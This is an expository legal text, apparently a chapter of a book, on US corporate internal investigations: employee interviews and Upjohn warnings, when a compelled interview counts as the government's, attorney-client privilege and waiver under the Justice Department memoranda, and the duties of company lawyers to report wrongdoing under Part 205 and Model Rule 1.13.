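An investigation can start with an employee's complaint, a newspaper article or a letter from a regulator. In *United States v. Coburn*, Judge McNulty (2023) described one at Cognizant, a technology company with large operations in India. In early 2016, the company began looking into allegations that people acting for it had paid bribes to renew operating licenses there.

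Either the company's managers or a committee of its board can hire the lawyers, a choice that matters because the managers may turn out to be suspects. In May 2006 the audit committee of Broadcom, a chipmaker, hired the law firm Irell & Manella to look into backdated stock options. Backdating means recording an option as granted on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, which makes the option worth more. Judge Tallman (2009), in *United States v. Ruehle*, noted that Broadcom's chief financial officer, William Ruehle, helped decide to hire outside lawyers and helped plan their work, although he was responsible for the accounts they were checking. Irell had worked for Broadcom since before 1998 and had made money on its shares. The board chose not to appoint a panel of independent directors. An Irell partner warned that the board would need one, with separate lawyers, if doubts arose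 about the managers' integrity.

In August 2016, a Cognizant vice president told the company's lawyers, from the firm DLA Piper, that the president, Gordon Coburn, and the general counsel, Steven Schwartz, had authorized a $2.5 million bribe for a planning permit. Schwartz had overseen many of the company's investigations. Cognizant immediately removed both men from any role in the inquiry.

The lawyers also have to secure the evidence before anyone can destroy it, typically by telling staff to keep their records and by copying laptops and phones. Cognizant's lawyers found notes on Schwartz's laptop from a 2014 conference call that appeared to be about the bribe. They also had the laptop checked for deleted files.

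The lawyers then conduct interviews. DLA Piper conducted 95 on the vice president's allegations alone. It let Schwartz bring one lawyer, who could not ask questions or take notes. Investigations of large banks can be much bigger. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described the law firm Paul Weiss's five-year investigation of Deutsche Bank. The firm interviewed more than 50 employees, many of them several times, and reviewed 158 million electronic documents.

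Paul Weiss wrote a report of its findings for prosecutors. DLA Piper gave them more than 100,000 pages of documents, pointing out the important ones, and detailed oral summaries, called "downloads", of 45 interviews.

Cognizant reported to the Justice Department less than two weeks after the vice president's accusation. In May 2018 it asked for a declination, stressing how much evidence it had provided about its former general counsel. The department granted one on February 13, 2019, and Cognizant gave up nearly $20 million in profit and paid the SEC a $6 million penalty. The next day a grand jury charged Coburn and Schwartz.

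### Why employees answer the questions

A company's lawyers owe their loyalty to the company, which may escape charges if they can show who was responsible for the misconduct. Under the Yates memorandum, issued in September 2015 by Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, a company had to give prosecutors all the relevant facts about those individuals to receive any cooperation credit. Yates also directed prosecutors to focus on individuals from the start. The Pilot Program followed seven months later. According to Ogletree Deakins' *Compelled Interviews Admissible in Criminal Prosecution Against Former Company President*, the two policies together meant that a company had to turn in the wrongdoers to avoid prosecution itself.

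In November 2018 the Justice Department narrowed what companies had to disclose for cooperation credit to facts about people who were substantially involved in the wrongdoing, so that companies would not spend months tracking down minor participants. In October 2021 it went back to requiring facts about everyone involved.

A suspect can refuse to answer a police officer's questions, but the Fifth Amendment doesn't protect employees from a private employer, which can usually fire them for refusing to talk. The lawyer who led Deutsche Bank's investigation testified that the choice was "to cooperate or find new employment, basically". Cognizant had a similar rule, which Schwartz had helped enforce.

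The threat of firing only works while the employee still has a job to lose, so the company has a reason to delay firing a suspect. In October 2016 Cognizant's lawyers told prosecutors that they wanted Schwartz to resign and that the company would fire him if he didn't, but that they hoped to question him a third time first. According to Schwartz, the company insisted that he do the interview to have "any hope" of keeping his job. He resigned instead. Cognizant later reminded prosecutors that it had kept key witnesses available for questioning by not firing them immediately.

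### The warning before an interview

Before interviewing an employee, the lawyers should give what US lawyers call an *Upjohn* warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case on corporate privilege. They explain that they represent only the company and that the attorney-client privilege over the conversation belongs to the company. The company can therefore tell the government what the employee says without the employee's permission. The employee may want to consult a separate lawyer.

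A clear warning may make an employee say less, but without one, the employee may reasonably think the company's lawyer also represents them, as Ruehle did.

Two Irell lawyers interviewed Ruehle on June 1, 2006. By then, shareholders had sued him personally over the stock options, and Irell had recently represented him in a different lawsuit. A week after the interview, the firm filed a court document on behalf of everyone named in one of the options cases, including him. When prosecutors later wanted to use his statements from the interview, Ruehle claimed they were privileged. The lawyers testified that they had warned him, but they had no notes of the warning, and he didn't remember one.

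The trial judge, who evidently believed Ruehle, barred the prosecution from using the statements and referred Irell to the California State Bar for possible discipline. In September 2009 the appeals court reversed the ban. It accepted that Irell had been Ruehle's lawyer as well as Broadcom's and, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2009) noted, agreed that Ruehle had not received a proper warning. But the privilege covers only what a client says in confidence, and Ruehle admitted he had known that Irell would give the facts to Broadcom's outside auditors. The court also held that a lawyer's breach of professional rules is not in itself a reason to exclude evidence.

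The prosecution won this point because Ruehle's position meant he knew about the plan to brief the auditors. A junior employee who didn't know would have had a stronger claim to privilege, and prosecutors might have lost the evidence, which would have made Broadcom's cooperation less valuable. A written record of the warning would have avoided most of the dispute, though Irell would still have had two clients with conflicting interests. In December 2009 the trial judge dismissed the charges against Ruehle because of how prosecutors had treated witnesses.

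### When a company's interview becomes the government's

In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use statements that police officers had made under threat of losing their jobs. An employee of a private company gets the same protection only by proving that the employer compelled the statement and that the employer's conduct is "fairly attributable to the government".

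The threat of dismissal normally proves compulsion. To decide whether the company's conduct is attributable to the government, courts look at whether the government coerced or strongly encouraged the company, controlled it, or acted jointly with it. The government must have influenced the particular act the employee complains about, such as the interview, and general involvement in the investigation isn't enough. If the employee proves both points, prosecutors may not use the statement or anything they learned from it, and they must show that their evidence came from an independent source.

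#### KPMG's legal fees

The courts applied the attribution test to legal fees in *United States v. Stein*. In 2004 federal prosecutors were investigating the accounting firm KPMG over fraudulent tax shelters. KPMG usually paid for its people's lawyers, but Justice Department policy at the time allowed prosecutors to count payments for culpable employees against a company. At a meeting that February, prosecutors asked what KPMG planned to do about fees. According to notes by one of the firm's lawyers, a prosecutor said they would look at any voluntary payments "under a microscope". About two weeks later KPMG capped the fees at $400,000 per person, made them conditional on cooperation with the government, and said it would stop paying them for anyone who was indicted.

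In *United States v. Stein* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found that KPMG had adopted this policy as a direct result of the government's "overwhelming influence", and that the government had therefore violated the defendants' Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer. Prosecutors could not cure the violation by later leaving the decision to KPMG. According to the blog post *Gimme Shelter* (2008), the court thought it unrealistic to expect the firm to decide in 2006 as if it had never been pressured. The court upheld the dismissal of all charges against thirteen former partners and employees because no other remedy would restore them to their earlier position.

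By then the Justice Department had told prosecutors to consider fees only if a company was paying them to impede an investigation. It revised its policy again around the time of the ruling, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Second Circuit Rules Against DOJ in KPMG Prosecution While DOJ Revises Policy* (2008).

#### Deutsche Bank's interviews

*Connolly* concerned LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on figures that large banks submitted. In April 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, asked Deutsche Bank to have outside lawyers "voluntarily" investigate its submissions and report back regularly. The bank's lead lawyer testified that the bank had to cooperate and could choose only how much.

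That November the regulator told Paul Weiss to interview three employees again, in person, along with colleagues who regularly dealt with two of them. Paul Weiss interviewed one of those colleagues, a trader named Gavin Black, three times by mid-2012 without a lawyer representing him, and gave the government summaries of the interviews. In 2014 the firm asked the government's permission to interview him again. An official told a Paul Weiss partner to question another employee as a prosecutor would. The government interviewed nobody from Deutsche Bank until late 2013, three and a half years after the regulator's letter.

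Chief Judge Colleen McMahon concluded that the government had outsourced its investigation to the bank, which made Black's compelled interviews attributable to the government, but she refused to overturn his conviction. Black had mostly denied wrongdoing in the interviews, and prosecutors had not used his statements at trial or before the grand jury. They had the same information from his own messages and from cooperating colleagues.

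In 2017, however, an appeals court in a related case ordered the dismissal of an indictment against two traders at Rabobank, another bank, because the US government had relied on testimony that a British regulator had compelled them to give. A colleague had read the testimony before becoming a government witness, and the government used what he had learned from it both to obtain the indictment and at trial.

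McMahon's finding of outsourcing has limited weight as precedent. The government declined to give her evidence of its own investigative work, so she decided the question on a one-sided record. The bank's lead lawyer had also testified that the Justice Department did not specifically ask him to interview Black, although the government conceded for this motion that the regulator's instructions covered Black. Because Black lost the motion anyway, other courts may treat the finding as nonbinding, according to WilmerHale's *Connolly Ruling Creates Complications for Prosecutors, Companies Seeking to Cooperate* (2019). *Outsourcing Ruling, 5 Years On* (Aganga-Williams and Nabutovsky, 2024) describes the decision as a warning rather than a turning point. An appeals court reversed Black's conviction in 2022 on different grounds, finding that prosecutors had not proved the bank's submissions false.

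#### Cognizant's interviews

Coburn and Schwartz relied on *Connolly* when they tried to keep their own interviews out of court. Judge McNulty agreed that Cognizant had compelled them to talk but ruled in July 2023 that the company had not acted for the government.

Coburn's only interview and Schwartz's first took place before Cognizant reported to the Justice Department, so prosecutors could not have arranged them. Schwartz's second interview came three weeks after the report. By then Cognizant's lawyers had been in touch with the government on at least eight days and had told it about the interview in advance. But McNulty found no evidence that prosecutors had asked for the interview or suggested any questions, and a prosecutor testified that he "knew not to do that".

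The government began interviewing witnesses itself after about five months, and eventually conducted 23 interviews and issued 25 grand jury subpoenas. Cognizant also had its own reasons to investigate, including possible shareholder lawsuits.

The two men had also asked Judge McNulty to make prosecutors search Cognizant's files for evidence that might help the defense. He refused because the government did not control those files, but he let the defendants subpoena the company themselves.

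In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of foreign-bribery cases. According to Abufarha, the acting US attorney in New Jersey concluded that *United States v. Coburn* should go to trial, but Alina Habba, who then took over the office, reconsidered and asked the court to drop the case. On April 3, 2025, a judge dismissed the charges permanently, so no jury heard the interviews. Cognizant had received its declination six years earlier for helping to build the case.

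### Weighing the evidence against employees' rights

The main argument for private investigations is that they find facts the government lacks the resources to uncover. Few prosecutors' offices could review 158 million documents for a single case. McMahon accepted that leaving the review to the bank's lawyers saved the government considerable time and money, but she held that convenience could not outweigh a constitutional right.

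Arlen and Buell (2020), in *The Law of Corporate Investigations and the Global Expansion of Corporate Criminal Enforcement*, argue that how well a leniency policy works depends on a country's rules on silence, employment, data privacy and legal privilege. These rules affect how easily companies and prosecutors can each collect evidence, and therefore how much prosecutors gain by rewarding companies for it. Where employers can't easily fire someone for refusing an interview, a company may have less evidence to offer prosecutors, so a country that copies American settlements without considering this difference may get fewer useful reports. Buell and Arlen (2019), in *The Fuel that Runs the Corporate Investigation Machine*, write that the US brings more successful criminal cases against large multinationals than any other country, and attribute this only partly to its broad rule of corporate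 liability.

Employees questioned in internal investigations lose protections they would have had against the state. Schwartz, like Black, had to answer questions or lose his job. Yet under the test in *Connolly* and *Coburn*, only Black's interviews counted as the government's, because of what officials had said to the company's lawyers. Prosecutors can stay within the rule by giving no instructions, and they seldom need to give any because the Justice Department publishes what it expects companies to hand over. The test therefore keeps prosecutors from openly directing a company's interviews but gives most employees little protection.

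A broader rule would also cause problems. If every interview by a company hoping for leniency counted as the government's, a company could damage a future prosecution just by asking its executives what happened. Companies also need to question their staff to stop the misconduct, correct their accounts and defend lawsuits. In a 2016 case that McNulty quoted, the Second Circuit wrote that treating all such conduct as the government's would be "incompatible with corporate governance and modern regulation".

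The damage might be smaller than this suggests, because the right against self-incrimination protects only the person who speaks. Even under a broader rule, prosecutors could have used the Cognizant vice president's statement against Coburn and Schwartz, though not against the vice president himself. They could also have used the company's emails and payment records. They would have lost what suspects said about themselves and any leads from it. The jury convicted Black without hearing any of his interviews with the bank's lawyers.

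## Attorney-client privilege as a price of cooperation

Lawyers' notes from interviews with a company's employees may be the best existing account of the crime. Attorney-client privilege lets the company withhold from an opponent confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. Work-product protection does the same for material the lawyers prepare in anticipation of litigation. A company can waive either protection, and from 1999 to 2008 the Justice Department's written policy let prosecutors count willingness to waive as cooperation.

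### Communications and facts

The leading case on corporate privilege began with a voluntary report. In January 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a questionnaire to all its foreign managers. He and outside lawyers then interviewed the managers and about 33 other people. In March Upjohn sent the SEC a report disclosing questionable payments and gave a copy to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS immediately opened a tax investigation, and in November it demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

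An appeals court held that the privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and are often the only ones who know what happened, so a lawyer needs to be able to talk to them in confidence to give good advice.

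The privilege covers what employees tell the lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The IRS could not make a manager reveal what he had written to Thomas, but it could ask him whether he had paid a bribe. Upjohn had given the IRS a list of the people its lawyers had questioned, and the IRS had already interviewed about 25 of them.

People who want a lawyer's notes still misread this distinction. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who sued over her employer's treatment of her hearing disability. She cited the passage about facts to request notes by the lawyer who had investigated her claim. The passage would have let her question witnesses about the events, but it did not entitle her to the notes.

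The Supreme Court also gave Thomas's notes strong protection as work product, because what a lawyer chooses to write down reveals what the lawyer thinks is important. An opponent can obtain some work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. But for notes of what witnesses said, the Court required a "far stronger showing".

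### Why a waiver is valuable and costly

In its 2003 guidance, the Department of Justice gave two main reasons why prosecutors want the notes. Prosecutors can learn what witnesses and suspects said without negotiating immunity or a cooperation deal with each of them. They can also use the notes to check whether the company has told them everything.

The company's main worry is usually that people outside the government will see the interview notes. In most federal courts, a company that gives privileged material to the government can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. Shareholders suing over a fall in the share price could then read the executives' own accounts of the fraud, organized by the company's lawyers.

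This makes reporting less attractive. In the earlier example of a company that finds a bribery scheme, reporting costs $55 million, including $20 million to settle lawsuits, and getting caught costs $130 million. Suppose the interview notes would add $15 million to the settlements, and that a company that stayed silent and got caught would keep its notes private. Reporting would then cost $70 million, and it would pay to report only if the chance of getting caught were above 54%, up from 42%.

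### Selective waiver

Courts could remove this drawback by allowing selective waiver, under which a company can show privileged material to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering several Midwestern states, allowed it in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given the SEC a law firm's report on a suspected slush fund for bribing customers' purchasing agents, and one of those customers sued and asked for the report. According to Holland & Knight (2012), the court feared that ordering disclosure would discourage companies from protecting shareholders by hiring independent lawyers to investigate.

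No other federal appeals court has followed it. In *In re Qwest* (2006), the telephone company Qwest had given the SEC and the Justice Department about 220,000 pages of privileged material during a fraud investigation. Lorman's *Tenth Circuit Addresses Selective Waiver of Attorney-Client Privilege* (2006) notes that Qwest's confidentiality agreements with both agencies expressly provided for selective waiver. Shareholders demanded the same material, and Qwest lost its bid to withhold it. Deseret News' *Qwest can't shield documents* quotes the court as saying that Qwest was in effect asking for "an entirely new privilege".

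Qwest's conduct also weakened the argument that companies won't cooperate without selective waiver. As Judge Murphy (2006) noted, the question was new to that court, so Qwest had handed over the material without assurance that the court would protect it.

*In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) shows that the rule applies even to someone who goes to the government as a victim. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and business adviser to the heirs of Superman's creators, had a dispute with DC Comics over the character. Someone who worked for Toberoff sent confidential documents to DC. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate the leak and gave them the documents. DC then argued that he had waived the privilege, and the appeals court agreed. The court reasoned partly that Congress had been unwilling to adopt selective waiver, according to Willamette Law Online's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). Ten federal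 appeals courts had rejected the doctrine by then, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012).

The privilege exists to help clients talk frankly to their lawyers, but selective waiver would encourage disclosure to the government. Selective waiver would also let a company share its lawyers' work with an agency that can grant it leniency while hiding the same work from the people it harmed. On the other hand, if a company withholds the notes because sharing them with the government would also waive the privilege against plaintiffs, neither the government nor the plaintiffs see them. Selective waiver would let the government see them and leave the plaintiffs no worse off.

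### The Holder, Thompson, McNulty and Filip memoranda

In June 1999 Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, issued the U.S. Department of Justice's first written criteria for charging companies. *Bringing Criminal Charges Against Corporations* (1999) let prosecutors consider whether a company had waived protections such as attorney-client privilege "if necessary" to make its disclosure complete. Holder wrote that a waiver was not an absolute requirement, and he left prosecutors free to ignore the criteria.

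Defense lawyers were not reassured. In *DOJ Reaffirms and Expands Aggressive Corporate Cooperation Guidelines*, Ben-Veniste and Rubin described an "all but explicit requirement" that a company waive privilege to avoid prosecution.

In January 2003, after a run of accounting scandals, Larry Thompson replaced Holder's guidance. He kept the passage on waiver almost word for word but told prosecutors to look harder at whether a company's cooperation was genuine. This gave companies more reason to fear that withholding their lawyers' notes would make their cooperation look fake to prosecutors.

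Opposition grew over the next few years. Demands for waivers had become commonplace, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice McNulty Memo Curtails Controversial Portions of Thompson Memo* (2006). Senator Arlen Specter chaired a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on these demands and on pressure over employees' legal fees, the issue in the KPMG case. The Sentencing Commission deleted language that had allowed judges to consider waivers when measuring cooperation, effective November 1, 2006.

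That December, Deputy Attorney General Paul McNulty divided privileged material into two categories. Category I was factual material, such as witness statements and chronologies. Category II was legal advice and lawyers' own analysis, which prosecutors were to seek only in rare circumstances. Prosecutors could ask for either category only if they had a legitimate need and written approval, which for Category II had to come from the deputy attorney general.

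McNulty barred prosecutors from penalizing a company that refused to hand over Category II material, but he let them reward one that agreed. When companies are competing for leniency, losing a reward feels much like being penalized. Prosecutors needed no approval to accept material that a company volunteered before anyone asked for it.

In 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill, H.R. 3013, to stop federal lawyers from basing cooperation credit on waivers of privilege. It never became law, but in August 2008 Mark Filip, McNulty's successor, adopted its central idea. Under Filip's guidance, the Department of Justice gives a company the same credit for disclosing a fact whether or not the fact appears in a privileged document.

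| Guidance | Could prosecutors ask for a waiver? | Could refusing count against the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Holder, 1999 | Yes, where appropriate | Yes |
| Thompson, 2003 | Yes, where appropriate | Yes |
| McNulty, 2006 | Yes, with a legitimate need and written approval | Yes for facts; no for legal advice and analysis |
| Filip, 2008 | No, with two exceptions | No, but withholding relevant facts could cost it credit |

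The exceptions cover a company that defends itself by claiming it followed its lawyers' advice, and communications that furthered a crime or fraud, which the privilege never protected.

Filip's rule is still in force. Some members of Congress wanted a statute as well, since a later deputy attorney general could change the policy again. The Congressional Research Service's *Prosecutorial Discretion in the Context of Corporate Attorney-Client Relations* (2010) lists new bills introduced in both houses after Filip's change.

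Commentators disagree about whether the earlier policies coerced companies into waiving privilege. *Of Coerced Waiver, Government Leverage, and Corporate Loyalty* argues that a threat of prosecution is not unduly coercive in itself, because otherwise no plea bargain would be enforceable. It adds that companies may have had other reasons to waive more often. But the Congressional Research Service notes that an indictment alone can destroy some companies. Many companies therefore have less room than an individual defendant to refuse and go to trial. The comparison with plea bargains is also imperfect because prosecutors don't normally ask a person who pleads guilty to hand over conversations with a defense lawyer.

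### Interview summaries and *SEC v. Herrera*

Prosecutors may no longer ask for a lawyer's interview notes, but a company that wants credit must still give the Department of Justice the relevant facts it learned in those interviews, along with their sources. Many companies try to do this without waiving privilege by having their lawyers describe the interviews aloud and hand over no documents, as Cognizant's lawyers did.

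*SEC v. Herrera* (2017) showed how little protection this may give. General Cable, the wire and cable company that also settled a bribery case, hired the law firm Morgan Lewis in 2012 to advise it on accounting errors in Brazil. According to Cohen & Gresser's *Mom (as Always) Was Right*, Morgan Lewis lawyers gave the SEC "oral downloads" of 12 interviews in October 2013. In December 2016 the SEC announced a $6.5 million penalty and cited the company's cooperation. A month later it brought fraud charges against two executives of a subsidiary. The executives' lawyers demanded Morgan Lewis's notes and memos of the interviews.

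Magistrate Judge Jonathan Goodman ordered the law firm to hand over the interview notes it had summarized for the SEC. NYU's *Oral Downloads of Interview Memoranda to Government Regulators Waive Work Product Protection* explains that he saw "little to no substantive distinction" between giving the SEC the notes and reading or summarizing them aloud.

Goodman thought waiver depended on how much the lawyers had revealed. According to the New York Law Journal's *Preserving Privilege in Government Investigations in Light of SEC v. Herrera* (2018), vague references or general impressions would not have waived protection, and a PowerPoint presentation the firm had given the SEC did not waive it. General Cable also kept its protection when the firm shared interview material with the company's auditor. Work-product protection normally survives disclosure to someone who is not an opponent, and Goodman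 thought the auditor and the company had a common interest.

The magistrate judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Oral Downloads of Counsel Interviews Waived Attorney Work Product Protection from Disclosure* (2017) reports that Morgan Lewis asked the judge to reconsider. But in 2022 the judge in the Cognizant case also found that the company had waived protection for its interview records by giving prosecutors detailed summaries of the interviews.

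A company therefore has to choose how much detail its lawyers give prosecutors. Saying that "several managers knew" probably keeps the lawyers' interview notes protected but earns little credit. Prosecutors can use an account of what the sales director said about each payment, but the director's defense lawyers may then get the notes, and shareholders may ask for them too. Skadden (2017) points out that the Justice Department and the SEC both tell companies they need not waive privilege, yet may withhold full credit from those that don't provide the facts.

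The company can avoid some of this by pointing prosecutors to the emails and payment records, which were never privileged, and making the sales director available for an interview. Under the Justice Department's 2008 guidance, a company didn't have to pass on what it had learned from its own interview if it had already provided the identical information in another way. But this doesn't work if the director has left the country or invokes the right to silence. The lawyers' notes are most useful to prosecutors and plaintiffs in those cases, because they may be the only record of what the director said.

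Filip's rule ended open requests for waivers and still protects legal advice well. It protects interview notes less well, because the facts prosecutors want are often hard to separate from the conversations in which the lawyers learned them.

Gorman and Winterhalter (2017), in *Protecting Attorney-Client Privilege and Attorney Work Product While Cooperating With the Government*, note that courts sometimes protect material even after a company has shared it with the government. But the company can't count on this, and it has to decide what to share long before a judge rules.

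### Investigations with more than one purpose

A company can waive the privilege only for communications it covers. The privilege applies to communications made to obtain legal advice, but companies also investigate because a regulation requires it or to decide whom to fire.

In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a former employee of a military contractor sued the company, alleging that it had defrauded the US government in Iraq, and asked for the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them because defense-contracting rules required such investigations, so in his view it would have investigated even if it had not wanted legal advice. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed the order. It held that the privilege applies if obtaining legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. It also protected interviews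 by non-lawyers working for the company's legal department.

*In re FirstEnergy* (2025) concerned how FirstEnergy, an electric utility, used its lawyers' findings. In 2020 prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives with taking bribes in return for a law that helped the company. Two internal investigations followed, as described in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, 2025). FirstEnergy settled with prosecutors in 2021 under a $230 million deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), but shareholders suing the company wanted the investigation records. A district court ordered FirstEnergy to hand them over, reasoning that the investigations had been for business purposes.

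On October 3, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, which had ruled against Upjohn in 1979, set that order aside. It held that legal advice stays protected even when a company uses it to make business decisions (DLA Piper, *Sixth Circuit protects privileged materials and work product from internal investigation*, 2025), and it rejected broad claims that FirstEnergy had waived its protections (McGuireWoods, *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work Product Principles for High-Stakes Internal Investigations*, 2025). Appeals courts seldom step in before a case is over. *6th Circ. FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges* (Goldstein and Kutcher, 2025) attributes this exception to the court's view that "predictable and certain" standards are essential.

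The ruling matters for leniency because a company earns credit for remediation by acting on what its lawyers find. If the district court's order had stood, a company that did so would have risked having to give its lawyers' files to the people suing it.

### Candor and concealment

The usual argument for the privilege is that people speak more freely when a conversation will stay confidential. This argument fits an individual who hires a lawyer better than an employee in an internal investigation. The company can disclose whatever the employee says, so a guilty employee who understands the lawyers' warning about this has little reason to be candid.

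The better argument for the privilege is that it makes companies more willing to investigate. As Arlen showed, a company may avoid looking for crime if its findings will be used against it. The privilege reduces that risk by letting the company's lawyers ask questions and write down the answers without automatically having to give the other side that record. In *Upjohn* the government argued that the fear of liability was reason enough for companies to seek legal advice. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that investigations would be shallower without the privilege, even if companies still carried them out. That answer also supports the ruling in *Kellogg Brown & Root*, because a regulation that forces a company to investigate can't easily make it investigate well.

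The justices offered no data for this claim, which is hard to test because nobody can observe the investigations companies would have conducted under a different rule.

The appeals court in *Upjohn* had worried that a broad privilege would create a "zone of silence" and encourage senior managers to ignore unpleasant facts. The Supreme Court replied that an opponent is no worse off than if the employee had never spoken to the lawyer, because the opponent can still investigate the facts. This is a good reply when the opponent can reach the witnesses, but it was weaker in *Upjohn* itself, where the witnesses were scattered around the world and, according to the government, the company had told employees not to answer questions it considered irrelevant. A private plaintiff is usually in an even worse position, because it can't offer witnesses immunity or ask a foreign government for help.

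The privilege is easiest to defend for legal advice, which prosecutors rarely need in order to prove what happened, and hardest to defend for an interview with a witness nobody else can question. Courts already have a way to treat such interviews differently, because *Upjohn* left open whether a strong enough need could justify disclosing a lawyer's notes that are protected only as work product. But if courts ordered disclosure often, lawyers might write less down, and the company would have a poorer record to draw on when it reports.

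## Reporting duties of company lawyers and auditors

A company's directors can't report a crime they don't know about, and an executive who took part in a fraud has good reason to hide it from them. US law therefore requires the lawyers and auditors of listed companies to report evidence of wrongdoing to people higher up in the company. Auditors must sometimes make sure that the evidence reaches the SEC as well.

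Congress gave auditors a reporting duty in 1995. The next year Richard Painter, a law professor, proposed a similar one for lawyers, and after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, 40 law professors took up the idea in a letter to the SEC. Halper, Hogan and Magid (2022), in *"Minimum Standards" for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC*, recount that the Senate added the proposal to its version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 only hours before passing it. Section 307 of the act gave the SEC 180 days to write minimum standards for lawyers who represent companies before the agency.

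### What a company lawyer must do

The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) sets out the resulting rule, known as Part 205. Suppose an outside lawyer helping to prepare a company's annual report finds an email suggesting that a customer has a secret right to return $50 million of goods the company has already counted as sold. Part 205 covers her because the report will go to the SEC, and it would also cover a lawyer on the company's own staff.

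The lawyer must act once she becomes aware of credible evidence, not just gossip, from which any prudent and competent lawyer would have to conclude that a material violation is "reasonably likely". "Reasonably likely" means more than possible, but the chance can be below 50%. The violation may be past, ongoing or about to happen. It may be a breach of US securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty (the loyalty and care that directors and officers owe the company) or a similar violation, but a breach of foreign law alone doesn't count.

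Nearly all the practicing lawyers who commented on the draft wanted the duty to apply only to a lawyer who actually believed there was a violation. The SEC thought this threshold too high, because a lawyer could read an email that pointed to a violation and avoid the duty by drawing no conclusion from it. But the SEC allowed for the lawyer's experience, the time available and her familiarity with the client, so a junior lawyer might reasonably miss something that a partner should not.

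The lawyer first tells the company's chief legal officer, or the chief legal officer and the chief executive together. The chief legal officer must look into the evidence, and then either explain to the lawyer why there was no violation or take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately. A response is good enough if it leaves the lawyer reasonably believing one of these things:

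- No material violation has happened or is about to.
- The company has taken suitable steps to stop, prevent or repair the violation.
- With the consent of the board or an independent committee, the company has had a lawyer review the evidence. It has then either largely carried out that lawyer's recommendations or learned that the lawyer can properly argue a "colorable" defense, meaning one with some basis in fact and law.

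The chief legal officer can't end the matter just by assuring the lawyer that nothing is wrong. The third response is more lenient, since a company that has broken the law may still have a colorable defense. But the company needs the consent of the board or one of its committees to use this response, so at least some directors will know about the problem.

If the lawyer gets no adequate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the audit committee, to another committee of outside directors or, if the company has neither, to the full board. She can go there directly if telling the executives would be futile. If the company fires her for reporting, she may tell the board about the firing. If she thinks the directors' response is also inadequate, she must tell them why, but Part 205 requires nothing more of her.

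A company can simplify a lawyer's reporting duty by setting up a special compliance committee of its board in advance. A lawyer who reports to that committee has met her duty and need not judge the company's response. The committee can notify the SEC if the company ignores its recommendations.

Part 205 also applies to outside lawyers who run internal investigations. Those working for the chief legal officer do not have to report to the board themselves. The officer must report their findings to the board unless the officer and the lawyers both reasonably believe there was no violation.

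A lawyer may report to the SEC without the client's consent in three situations: to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, to stop the company from committing perjury or fraud in an SEC proceeding, or to repair substantial injury from a violation in which the company used the lawyer's services. The $50 million sale could fall under the first if the company has not yet issued its annual report. Part 205 doesn't require the lawyer to report to the SEC, though in some circumstances she could earn a whistleblower reward for doing so.

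### The "noisy withdrawal" proposal

The SEC's first draft, published in November 2002, went further. It would have required a company's lawyer, in some cases, to resign and notify the SEC of the resignation if the directors failed to deal with a serious violation. Even if the notice gave no details, the SEC would have known which company to investigate.

The SEC received 167 timely comment letters on the draft. Critics questioned whether the agency had the power to impose such a duty and warned that clients would stop trusting their lawyers. Most commenters who addressed the rule's effects abroad thought it would conflict with lawyers' obligations in their home countries. Others predicted that companies would seek less legal advice and conduct fewer investigations, leaving some violations undiscovered. *They're Here! Sort of* (Goldstein 2003) describes a "firestorm of controversy" that coincided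 with the statutory deadline. In January 2003 the SEC adopted the duty to report inside the company and put off a decision on noisy withdrawal.

The SEC also proposed an alternative in which the lawyer would still resign, but the company would have to report the resignation to the SEC. This would have spared lawyers from informing on their clients. The SEC adopted neither version, and Halper and colleagues doubt that it still can under section 307, because the 180-day deadline passed in January 2003.

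The prediction about fewer investigations resembles Arlen's argument that a company has less reason to look for crime if looking makes punishment more likely. However, Part 205 already lets a lawyer report to the SEC, so a guilty executive can't count on her silence. A lawyer who volunteers information against a client may have trouble finding other clients, so noisy withdrawal would have made disclosure more likely by removing her choice.

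### How Model Rule 1.13 differs

Lawyers also answer to the states that license them. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which states adopt with their own changes. Like Part 205, Model Rule 1.13 treats the company as the client, rather than the executives who instruct the lawyer.

Model Rule 1.13 has a higher threshold than Part 205. A lawyer must act only if she *knows* that someone in the organization is violating, or intends to violate, the law or a duty to the organization in a way likely to cause it substantial injury. She must then refer the matter upward, if necessary to the board, unless she reasonably believes that the organization's interests don't require it. A suspicious email could therefore create a duty under Part 205 but not under Rule 1.13.

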